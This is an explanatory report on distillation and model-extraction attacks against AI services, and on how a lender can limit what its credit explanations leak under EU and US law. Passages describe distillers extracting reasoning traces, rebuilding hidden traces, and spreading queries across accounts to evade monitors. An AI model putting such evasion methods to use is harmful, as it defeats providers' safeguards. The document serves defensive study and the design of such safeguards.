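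It is harder to establish how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models than whether the campaigns took place. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The newsletter Interconnects called the matter complex in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post responding to Anthropic's February accusations. Measuring the contribution would require comparing a model trained with the extracted data to the same model trained without it, since counting exchanges is not enough. Only the accused companies could run that comparison on their own models.

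Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, so a substantial benefit is plausible. But the experiment with R1 as the helper suggests that a company with its own strong reasoning model may gain much less than one starting from a weak model.

### When distillation breaks the rules

Both Anthropic and the US agencies describe distillation itself as a legitimate technique. Developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The lender would take nothing from anyone if it trained a small model on the answers of a large model it owned. It could also use the traces of an open model, if the license allowed that.

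Training on a commercial model's answers can break the provider's terms even if the customer pays for every query. Anthropic's terms, for example, prohibit using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic uses "illicit distillation" only for covert, large-scale campaigns to copy a model's abilities without permission, and says that such campaigns typically depend on fraud. Using stolen payment cards or login details is a separate wrong, whatever the attacker does with the answers.

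The agencies' list mixes these cases. It includes GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI released that model for anyone to download and run. Training on its outputs does not require access to OpenAI's service, so it is weak evidence that Moonshot breached the service's terms.

### What the providers changed and what it costs

Providers began by hiding the traces. Interconnects suggests that Google probably stopped showing the full reasoning of its Gemini models because it feared distillation. Anthropic now has Claude summarize its reasoning, and has limited how new accounts can edit earlier parts of a conversation. It also uses classifiers to detect extraction and asks some customers to verify their identity.

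In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that "early evidence" showed its new methods had cut the data collected by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same result as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so part of the fall could come from distillers who became harder to detect. If the cut applied evenly to a campaign the size of Alibaba's, between 1.5 and 15 million exchanges would still get through, far more than the 10,000 that Zhang and colleagues used.

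OpenAI measured success per attempt instead. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attacks extracted hidden reasoning from earlier prompts 54.0 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra. Six AI models played the attackers, according to 新智元. A low average can still hide a serious weakness. If one prompt in 500 worked every time, the success rate would be 0.2 percent, but an attacker who found that prompt could keep using it. OpenAI also bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for coordinated distillation.

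Anthropic's classifiers can also block legitimate requests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts their false positive rate at under 0.1 percent, or fewer than 10,000 of every 10 million legitimate requests, but notes that the company may charge customers for legitimate requests that it blocks.

Hiding traces also makes a model harder to supervise. O'Shei argues that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them, because the first sign that an automated process is going wrong is often in a trace. If the lender's model began refusing people for a reason the lender had forbidden, that reason might appear in the full trace but not in a short summary.

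The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers without knowing why. Willison (2026) drew attention to a similar measure at Anthropic, which announced invisible limits on the use of Fable 5 to develop competing models. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Its measures against distillation are separate, and customers can see when they apply.

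### Traces that are hard to learn from

Some researchers want to keep traces visible but make them poor training material. Zhang and colleagues describe two such methods, antidistillation sampling and DOGe, which produce traces that lead to correct answers but are deliberately hard to imitate. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) instead proposes rewriting finished traces in a way meant to keep their information for human readers. The researchers trained student models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on the original or rewritten traces and compared their results in mathematics, science and programming.

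This comparison does not cover some ways an attacker could get around such traces. The attacker could discard them and rebuild new ones from the answers, which is why Zhang and colleagues argue that hard-to-imitate reasoning makes a model less transparent without preventing theft. Their results suggest that rebuilding works best when the attacker also has a good helper model or informative summaries. The attacker could also rewrite the traces again to suit the student, since the refined traces in *Beyond the Answer* taught students more than the originals did. A student that learns little from altered traces at first might still catch up through reinforcement learning, as Javaheri and colleagues found with some other defenses. They suggest that defenses could work better if they considered a whole batch of responses instead of each one separately.

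## Deciding which explanations to release

An AI company can usually hide a model's reasoning trace, but a lender that refuses someone a loan often has a legal duty to explain why. The lender can still choose who receives the explanation and how much detail to include.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

When a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets that person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved." The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about credit scoring.

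A mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested very good credit. An Austrian court asked an expert what information the company had to give her. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value. If a lender had to send such a list, any applicant could copy its whole model from one letter.

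The Court of Justice set a different standard. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the customer to understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court also quoted EU guidelines that do not necessarily require a company to disclose its full algorithm. It added that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is close to a counterfactual, so the one format the Court suggests can also give an attacker a point on the decision boundary.

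The words "actually applied" mean that the lender can simplify an explanation to protect its model but cannot send a false one. The ruling also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain its assessment, even though the refusal came from the mobile operator. A lender that scores applicants for other companies could therefore have to give those applicants an explanation itself.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as a real customer's record that the lender's software returns as a counterfactual. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would expose a trade secret, and the Court ruled that EU law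 does not allow this.

Under EU law, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A lender that returned exact weights to every dealer would find it hard to show it had done so.

### The AI Act's uncertain starting date

The EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation, which also covers decisions that people make with the help of AI. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, an organization that uses certain high-risk AI systems must explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision to anyone the decision adversely affects. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so it would matter to the lender mainly when an employee makes the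 final decision after seeing the model's score.

It is unclear whether this right already applies to credit scoring. Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs (2025) gave the starting date as August 2, 2026 in a guide for consumers, but the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the amendment kept the general starting date but moved the requirements for credit scoring and similar systems to December 2, 2027.

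The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. But it postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems. The law also exempts most systems in use before the new date, unless their design later changes significantly. The lender retrains its model every year, and it is also unclear whether retraining counts as such a change.

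The lender should act as if Article 86 already applies, because the extra cost is probably small. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organization, argues that the Court's reading of the GDPR carries over to the AI Act. It also says people must receive enough information to recognize breaches of the AI Act, such as a lack of human oversight. BEUC asks for official guidelines. A manual for businesses by Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs (2025) acknowledges that Article 86 does not give companies detailed instructions.

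### Reasons for refusal in the United States

US law requires less detail. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender has 30 days to tell an applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. In its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requires the principal reasons and advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. But the reasons must be factors that the model scored, and the lender cannot leave out any principal reason.

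The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One compares the applicant with the average for all applicants, and another with the average for those who only just passed. For example, an applicant might have an income of $45,000, a debt burden of 35 percent and two years in the job. The averages might be $55,000, 25 percent and six years for all applicants, and $48,000, 30 percent and three years for those who only just passed.

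| Factor | Points below all applicants | Points below those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 8 | 2.4 |
| Debt | 6 | 3 |
| Time in the job | 8 | 2 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method selects income and time in the job, and the second selects debt and income. The letter contains only the names of these factors, so the applicant never sees the points or the averages behind them.

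A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, can require lenders to disclose more. According to the CFPB, where the law applies, a lender that used a credit score to refuse someone must disclose the score and up to four key factors behind it (five if one is the number of credit inquiries). The lender should check whether this covers its own score or only scores it buys.

The CFPB withdrew two circulars on these rules on May 12, 2025, one on credit decisions based on complex algorithms and one on sample forms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the withdrawals are not necessarily final. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the law and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the circulars.

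### What the rules do not require

None of these rules specifically requires gradients, SHAP values, base values or bin edges. They also give no one a right to explanations for invented applicants, because the rights belong to people about whom a company has made a decision. The GDPR describes using the right of access "at reasonable intervals," which is very different from sending thousands of automated requests. When someone asks for their data electronically, the GDPR requires a commonly used electronic format, but an ordinary document should satisfy that.

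The European limits are less certain than the American ones. The Court of Justice did not rule on each item in the expert's list, so an authority or court could still order a lender to disclose the points it gave an applicant for each factor.

### Choosing the recipient

In the arrangement described so far, the dealer receives the explanation along with the decision. The lender could instead send the dealer only the decision and mail the explanation directly to the applicant. Dealers could then no longer advise customers on the spot, but a dishonest dealer would also lose the easiest way to collect explanations, although some customers might hand over their letters.

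A letter can also harm the applicant if it reaches the wrong person. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks that infer someone's private data from a stolen or shared report of their SHAP values. They therefore recommend treating explanations as sensitive data.

Auditors and developers need more detail than applicants. An auditor has to check that the letters match the model, and a developer may need every SHAP value to find an error. The lender can give them access to this detail on its own systems and record what they open. This would be less convenient for them, but someone who stole an auditor's files would get fewer SHAP values.

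### Choosing the format

Allana and colleagues note that many commercial machine-learning services use feature attributions, although ordinary users find them hard to understand. Applicants would therefore lose little if the lender gave reasons in words instead of SHAP values, and an attacker could no longer use the numbers in two letters to calculate the share of customers under 25.

Even a ranked list of reasons can reveal something about the weights if the attacker can submit made-up applications. Suppose the lender ranks its reasons by SHAP value. Debt moves above income in the list when the debt burden passes 38.3 percent for an applicant earning $45,000, and 31.7 percent for one earning $50,000. A $5,000 difference in income therefore counts as much as about 6.7 percentage points of debt, which gives the ratio between the two weights. Listing the reasons alphabetically, where the law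 allows it, would hide the ranking but not which factors made the list.

### Choosing the precision

The refused applicant would have needed an income of at least $52,500. The lender could round this to a multiple of $5,000, but it has to round up. At $50,000, the applicant would score only 43, so the advice would be false. At $55,000, the score would be 47, though the letter would overstate the required income by $2,500.

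An attacker who knows the rounding rule learns only that the cutoff is between $50,000 and $55,000. The attacker then needs six more queries that return labels to locate it within $100, compared with ten if they had no letter and had to search between $45,000 and $100,000. Rounding therefore does little against a dealer who can keep querying the service, but it helps more against someone who has only a collection of letters.

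### Choosing the number of alternatives

The lender could tell the applicant about three alternatives: $7,500 more income, a debt burden 10 percentage points lower, or three more years in the job. Each would add exactly six points to the score, so one year in the job counts as much as $2,500 of income or about 3.3 percentage points of debt burden. Anyone who sees the letter and the application can work out the lender's whole decision rule if they know the model is a weighted sum.

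If a letter gives only one alternative, the attacker learns one point on the boundary. Three suitable letters to different applicants would still be enough to recover this simple model if the figures were exact. Three points can't describe the boundary of a more complicated model, so limiting the alternatives would deny the attacker more.

However, the applicant could receive a suggestion they cannot follow. The lender can make this less likely by asking on the application form which factor the person could most easily change. It should not let the applicant change that answer after a refusal and request another letter, because repeated requests would reveal the other alternatives.

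### Choosing whose records to explain

The lender should give explanations only for real applications from people whose identity it has checked. Many of the extraction attacks depend on choosing the most revealing inputs, which an attacker could no longer do. Honest applicants would also lose the chance to try out different incomes and debts before applying.

Refusals need more explanation than approvals. In the US, a lender can notify someone of an approval just by providing the money. The GDPR right is not limited to refusals, so an approved applicant in Europe could also ask how the lender decided. The lender could answer by describing the data and principles it used, without giving a counterfactual. Most applicants would lose little, and an attacker would not get boundary points from both sides.

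The choice of records also affects what an explanation contains. The lender should not return real customers as counterfactuals. If it releases SHAP values at all, it should calculate them with public background data instead of customer records. The explanation would then compare the recipient with the general public, which may be less relevant, but it would not expose the customers' averages to an attacker.

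### What a cloud service returns

A lender that rents its explanation software needs to check what the software sends out. If the lender connected its dealers' software directly to a service like the AWS one described earlier, the dealers could receive SHAP values with every score, which is far more than the law requires. They could then calculate the base value even if the service did not return it.

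The lender should therefore keep the full response on its own system and build the letter from it. Before launch and after every software update, it should check a raw response for scores, base values, bin edges, reference records and unnecessary decimal places, because a dashboard may show only some of what the service returns.

### The lender's decision

These choices lead to a different release for each group.

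| Recipient | Receives | Does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants | The data used, the main reasons in words and one rounded alternative | SHAP values, more alternatives, or a score unless the law requires it |
| Regulator | The model, full explanations and background data it needs | Data unrelated to its work |
| Dealers and shops | The decision, plus the applicant's letter if they have to deliver it | Scores, numerical explanations or explanations of invented applicants |

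The applicant's letter would name income, debt payments and time in the job as the data used, and give the main reasons for the refusal. It might add that a debt burden of 25 percent or less would have led to approval if nothing else had changed. US law does not require that addition, but it is the most useful part for the applicant. A dealer could find almost everything it reveals with about ten ordinary queries.

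The regulator should get the most detail because it has to check that the letters are true. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can demand all the information it needs, and its staff have a duty of professional secrecy. The lender should mark its trade secrets clearly and, where possible, offer supervised access to the model instead of copies, which could leak.

Dealers and shops are the most likely attackers, because they can send many requests and would save money with a copy of the model. They do not need numerical explanations to make a sale. Some may still have to explain a refusal, for example a shop that provides the credit itself and uses the lender's model to decide. US rules also let a third party deliver the reasons. In those cases, the lender should supply the finished letter for that applicant, so that the shop can meet its duty without receiving the numbers behind the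 reasons.

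## Defenses and how to check that they hold

Besides limiting what it releases, the lender can change its training data, its model or its answers. Oksuz and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a defense works should state which secret it protects and which way of obtaining that secret it blocks. A method that hides one customer's record may not protect the age mix of the lender's customers or the lender's scoring function.

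### Why differential privacy leaves a group's share visible

Differential privacy is the standard protection for individual records. A training procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record and any set $O$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(S)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(S')\in O]+\delta$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, training is almost equally likely to produce a given model whether or not any one customer's data is included. The usual method for neural networks, DP-SGD, limits how far each record can move the model in a training step and adds random noise.

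Suppose the lender published the number of its customers under 25, with enough noise for $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$. The standard noise would change the count by three or less 95 percent of the time. Readers could not tell whether a particular person was among the 3,000, but they would still learn that about 30 percent of the 10,000 customers are under 25.

The guarantee weakens as more records differ. For $k$ records, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Raising the share of young customers from 30 to 50 percent means replacing 2,000 records, and a factor of $e^{2000}$ is too large to rule anything out. To reduce the factor to $e$, the lender would need $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, and the noise would then change the count by 2,000 on average.

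Training a model with differential privacy does not stop an attacker from copying its scoring function. Differential privacy also protects records only in the steps that use it, so if a lender calculates SHAP values with customer records as background data, those records need separate protection.

### Hiding the share itself

The lender could change the share of young customers before training by keeping all 3,000 of them and drawing 3,000 of the others at random, so that young customers make up half the training data. An attacker who inferred the share correctly would then learn only the lender's target. The target should come from public information, since an attacker could reverse a rule such as "10 points above the true share". The lender should also hide the size of the training set, because an attacker could halve 6,000 to get the number of young customers.

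This discards 4,000 records and can distort predictions. In the earlier example of similar applicants, a model that does not use age would learn a repayment rate of 80 percent from the balanced data, but only 76 percent of the lender's actual customers repay. Correcting the prediction afterwards would bring back the leak.

Two frameworks, Pufferfish and attribute privacy, adapt the definition of differential privacy so that the owner can name a property of the whole dataset as the secret. Any given result must then be almost as likely if 30 percent of the customers are young as if 50 percent are. If the two probabilities differ by at most a factor of $e^{0.1}$, an attacker who initially considers the two shares equally likely could guess correctly at most 52.5 percent of the time. But the noise has to hide a difference of 2,000 customers, and the guarantee depends on assumptions about how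 the data arise. Huang, Yadav and colleagues say in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) that such frameworks still lack practical versions for machine-learning models.

### Fair fine-tuning

In *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, Naidu (2026) proposes finetuning a trained model on data from the group that its training data lacked. The finetuning penalizes $\Delta_{\text{EO}}$, the largest difference between the two groups in how often the model gives a positive answer to members with the same true outcome. It also reuses some of the original data to preserve what the model learned from it.

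Naidu trained income classifiers on data about men only, then measured the difference in their accuracy between men and women. The Loss Test relies on this difference.

| Training | Accuracy gap, in points | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|
| Men only | 14.3 | 79.7% |
| Men only, DP-SGD with $\varepsilon = 1$ | 13.2 | 78.6% |
| Extra training without the fairness penalty | 4.2 | Not reported |
| Fair fine-tuning | 2.5 | 75.7% |

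DP-SGD barely helped, as the theory predicts. Fair fine-tuning nearly closed the gap, but most of the improvement came from adding data about women rather than the fairness penalty. Fine-tuning reduced accuracy more in a similar test on race, where accuracy for white people fell from 79.7 to 71.1 percent. On COMPAS, the small initial gap grew from 2.0 to 3.4 points.

These tests provide little evidence about the lender's choice between 30 and 50 percent. When women made up at least 10 percent of the original training data, the gap was at most 1.6 points even without a defense, so the Loss Test had almost nothing to detect. Naidu did not test the KL attack, which can detect much smaller differences. The defender must also know in advance which property the attacker wants to infer.

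Naidu also derives an upper bound of $\Delta_{\text{EO}}$ on the attacker's advantage. But the proof compares one model's answers for two groups of people, while an attacker can compare two models' answers for the same person. With the similar applicants, the models trained on 30 and 50 percent young customers each treat the age groups identically, so $\Delta_{\text{EO}}$ is zero. Yet an attacker can tell the models apart from a single score, which is 76 percent for one and 80 percent for the other. Naidu acknowledges that stronger attacks may find signals that the bound does not cover.

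### Steering a language model toward a chosen share

A chatbot's owner can change the share that its generated text suggests without retraining on different data. Huang and colleagues did this with two common alignment methods. DPO trains a model to prefer one of two texts. GRPO has the model write a group of texts and rewards some of them. If $r$ is the share of the group with the property, $r_t$ is the target and $P(o)$ is 1 when text $o$ has the property and 0 when it does not, the reward is

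$$R(o)=\begin{cases}P(o) & \text{if } r<r_t-\epsilon\\ 1-P(o) & \text{if } r>r_t+\epsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For example, if 30 percent of the conversations the lender's chatbot wrote involved young customers and the target was 50 percent, training would reward conversations with young customers until their share was within $\epsilon$ of the target.

The next table shows results for the share of female patients, using Llama 1 in chat-completion mode. Larger errors mean better protection, and always guessing 50 percent would give an error of 13.0 points.

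| Defense | Sampling attack's error | Word-frequency attack's error | Answer quality (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 84.1 |
| Resampling the training data | 13.9 | 13.4 | 84.5 |
| Changing the randomness of word choice | 9.2 | 28.9 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 84.2 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 84.1 |

DPO and GRPO defeated the sampling attack but only partly blocked the word-frequency attack. The quality scores are a weak test of how much the defenses reduce performance, because the model scored 84.6 before any medical training. A medical calculation task is more informative, since training raised accuracy on it from 17 to 37 percent. Resampling lowered that accuracy to 35 percent, while DPO and GRPO kept it at about 37.

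The attack's error of 17.4 points under DPO looks better for the defender than guessing would, but it may hide a leak. On average, the true shares were 13.0 points from the target and the model's output was 4.3 points from it. These distances add up to the attack's error only if the output and the true share are nearly always on opposite sides of the target. An attacker who knew about the defense could therefore take an output slightly above 50 percent as a sign that the true share was below 50. Huang and colleagues did not test such an attacker.

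The evaluation included four prompts that the defense had not trained on. The sampling attack's error was 11.7 points with DPO and 7.6 with GRPO, so some of the leak returned. On these prompts, the frequency of the word "her" still correlated at about 0.9 with the true share of female patients.

### Making the scoring function harder to copy

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov wrote in 2020 that adding noise or returning only labels would easily break their exact attack on neural networks. By 2026, Ito and colleagues could extract small networks from labels alone. Returning only labels protects a linear model even less. According to Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, copying a linear model with $d$ inputs to within an error of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ queries, so halving the error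 takes only a few more queries when there are three inputs.

The lender could also limit the number of queries. *OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models while keeping control over their use, gives a theoretical cap on the number of answers $N$:

$$N < c\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $d$ measures the model's complexity, $\varepsilon$ is the error tolerance, $\delta$ is a probability of failure and $c$ is an unspecified constant. With $d = 4$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the fraction is about 2,800. But the formula applies to randomly drawn inputs. An attacker who chose the inputs needed about 20 labels to recover the lender's two-input boundary, so the cap can't be used to set a safe limit.

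A service can look for unusual queries instead of counting them. PRADA, a detector that Magara and colleagues cite, flags clients whose queries are abnormally distributed. It examines the distances between a client's queries, because inputs that attackers generate step by step tend to be spaced differently from real ones.

A detector has little to examine if the attack is short. One suitable counterfactual reveals a linear boundary, and a request for it can look like an honest applicant's. For a longer attack, a dealer could spread 1,000 queries over 50 accounts, 20 from each. A stricter detector would catch more attackers but also flag more honest dealers. Hooda and colleagues analyze this trade-off in *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* for attacks that look for inputs a model misclassifies, and it also applies to extraction.

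Monitoring also has a theoretical limit. Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, calls a monitor complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers and stops them from copying the model. Karchmer proves that no efficient monitor with a basic form of completeness can be sound for models that a decision tree of moderate (polynomial) size can represent. The attacker disguises the useful queries so that the monitor cannot distinguish them from ordinary ones, then decodes the answers.

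The proof assumes that learning parity with noise is hard. This is the problem of recovering hidden bits from sums of those bits when some of the sums are wrong. The result covers a broad class of models, but it does not mean that every attack on the lender would go unnoticed. It also does not cover defenses that alter answers or check callers' identities.

Random alterations offer limited protection. If the lender reversed each label with 10 percent probability, an attacker could send the same application five times and take the majority answer, which would be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that random changes of this kind increase the number of queries only by a logarithmic factor.

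*QUEEN* (2024) describes a more targeted way to alter answers. The service answers a limited number of sensitive queries honestly, then returns answers that push a copy's training in the wrong direction. If the honest confidence is $y$ and the copy would predict $\hat y$, the service can return $2\hat y-y$. For an honest confidence of 0.80 and a copy that predicts 0.70, it returns 0.60, and training on that answer lowers the copy's prediction, moving it further from 0.80. The paper also gives a lower bound on an attacker's error in recovering the honest answers. For the lender, false scores could mislead dealers and contradict the applicants' letters, so withholding scores is simpler.

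The service can also make callers do computational work for each answer, as *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes. A watermark, such as a set of unusual answers that a copy would inherit, can help the lender prove copying afterwards but does not prevent copying.

### Protecting the explanations

Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024) trained a neural network to generate counterfactuals and applied differential privacy during its training (*Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*). Their attacker sent 1,000 random queries without knowing the distribution of the training data. The private counterfactuals reduced the surrogate's agreement with the target toward the level of an attack without counterfactuals, but they were worse explanations. *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy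 and Predictive Performance* (2025) reports the same trade-off and a loss in the model's own performance.

The protection against copying is a side effect, because differential privacy does not guarantee that the decision boundary stays secret. Suppose the lender trained a linear model with differential privacy and returned exact nearest counterfactuals calculated from it. The customers' records would keep their formal protection, since further calculations on a private model cannot weaken it, but one counterfactual could still reveal the boundary.

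Zhong, Chen and Rudin designed the Faithful Defense method for models made of if-then rules (*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, 2025). It explains a refusal with the rule that caused it plus further conditions that the applicant meets. It chooses these conditions so that the explanation fits as few training records as possible, and it reuses an earlier explanation when one fits.

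Suppose the lender's small tree refuses an applicant with an income of 35, a debt burden of 45 percent and one year in the job. The tree's rule is "income of 40 or less", which fits 3,000 customers. Adding "debt above 40 percent" to the explanation might reduce that to 900, and also adding "less than two years in the job" might reduce it to 200. Everyone who fits the longer explanation would still be refused, but the attacker learns about a much smaller group.

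Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three credit datasets with up to 2,000 queries. It revealed less than the bare rule or the rule with randomly chosen conditions, and in some tests the attacker did about as well as with no explanation. The advantage was less clear on one dataset. Against an attack that altered the most important inputs, the method sometimes matched or beat LIME for the first 1,000 queries and was slightly worse after that.

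An applicant could easily misread such an explanation. In the example, paying off debt would not help, because the low income alone is enough for a refusal. The tree does not use time in the job, and US rules require the stated reasons to be factors that the model scored. Zhong and colleagues suggest adding a notice that there may be other reasons, but that would not correct either problem. The lender would at least have to restrict the added conditions to factors in its model, and it should take legal advice before using them.

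Changing the numbers in an explanation can offer very little protection. Oksuz and colleagues describe a test in which small deliberate changes to explanations altered the accuracy of the DMEAE extraction attack by 0.49 points on photographs of house numbers and 0.65 on CIFAR-10. Another defense, MemGuard, alters confidence scores to prevent membership inference but leaves explanations unchanged, so attacks that used explanations still had AUCs of 0.872 to 0.885.

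### Testing with an attacker who adapts

A defense can pass a test only because the attacker does not know about the defense. The lender should therefore let the tester redesign the attack to get around it.

1. State the secret, the acquisition path and the result that would count as success. For the age mix, that could be a distinguishing accuracy of no more than 55 percent.
2. Run the attack without the defense. If it already fails, its failure against the defended model proves nothing.
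3. Tell the attacker how the defense works. In a property inference test, the attacker should apply the same defense to the shadow models.
4. Let the attacker repeat queries, average the answers and make small changes to the inputs. If the defense limits queries per account, allow several accounts.
5. Let the attacker ignore the released explanations, calculate substitutes from predictions or auxiliary data, and combine everything the service returns.
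6. Report the attack's success beside the model's accuracy and the quality of the explanations. For counterfactuals, check how often the suggested change would really lead to approval. For a query monitor, count the honest callers it blocks.

Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025), in *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, show how to report such results together. They tested synthetic training data, differential privacy and noise on feature attributions as defenses against attribute inference. In the best case, the attack's risk fell by 49.47 percent while the model kept its utility and the quality of its explanations. That figure does not apply to property inference or extraction, but the lender could measure attack risk, utility and explanation quality for those attacks too.

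### A worked case for the lender

Suppose the lender still returns SHAP values to dealers but wants to hide the share of its background customers who are under 25. In the earlier example, the SHAP value for the under-25 feature was −0.28 for applicants under 25 and +0.12 for older ones, which revealed that the share was 30 percent. To hide it, the lender adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each value.

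| Defense | What the attacker does | Typical error in the estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| New noise for each request | Sends one young and one older applicant | About 19 points |
| New noise for each request | Sends each applicant 100 times and averages | About 2 points |
| Fixed noise for each applicant | Averages 100 different applicants from each age group | About 2 points |
| Noise and public background data | Averages any number of answers | Learns only the public share |

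The defense would pass a test that stopped at the first row, but an attacker can defeat it by repeating the requests and averaging the results. Fixing the noise for each applicant does not help. In a weighted sum, the SHAP value for age does not depend on the other inputs, so the attacker can vary the incomes and average again. The noise would also harm honest users by giving the age value the wrong sign for about 12 percent of older applicants.

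Using public background data closes this leak without adding noise. The tester should then run the best attack on scores alone, because the model itself may still reveal the age mix. The new background data also does not protect the scoring function. The difference between a young and an older applicant's SHAP values is still −0.40, the exact weight, so the lender would have to stop sending dealers SHAP values to keep that weight out of its explanations.
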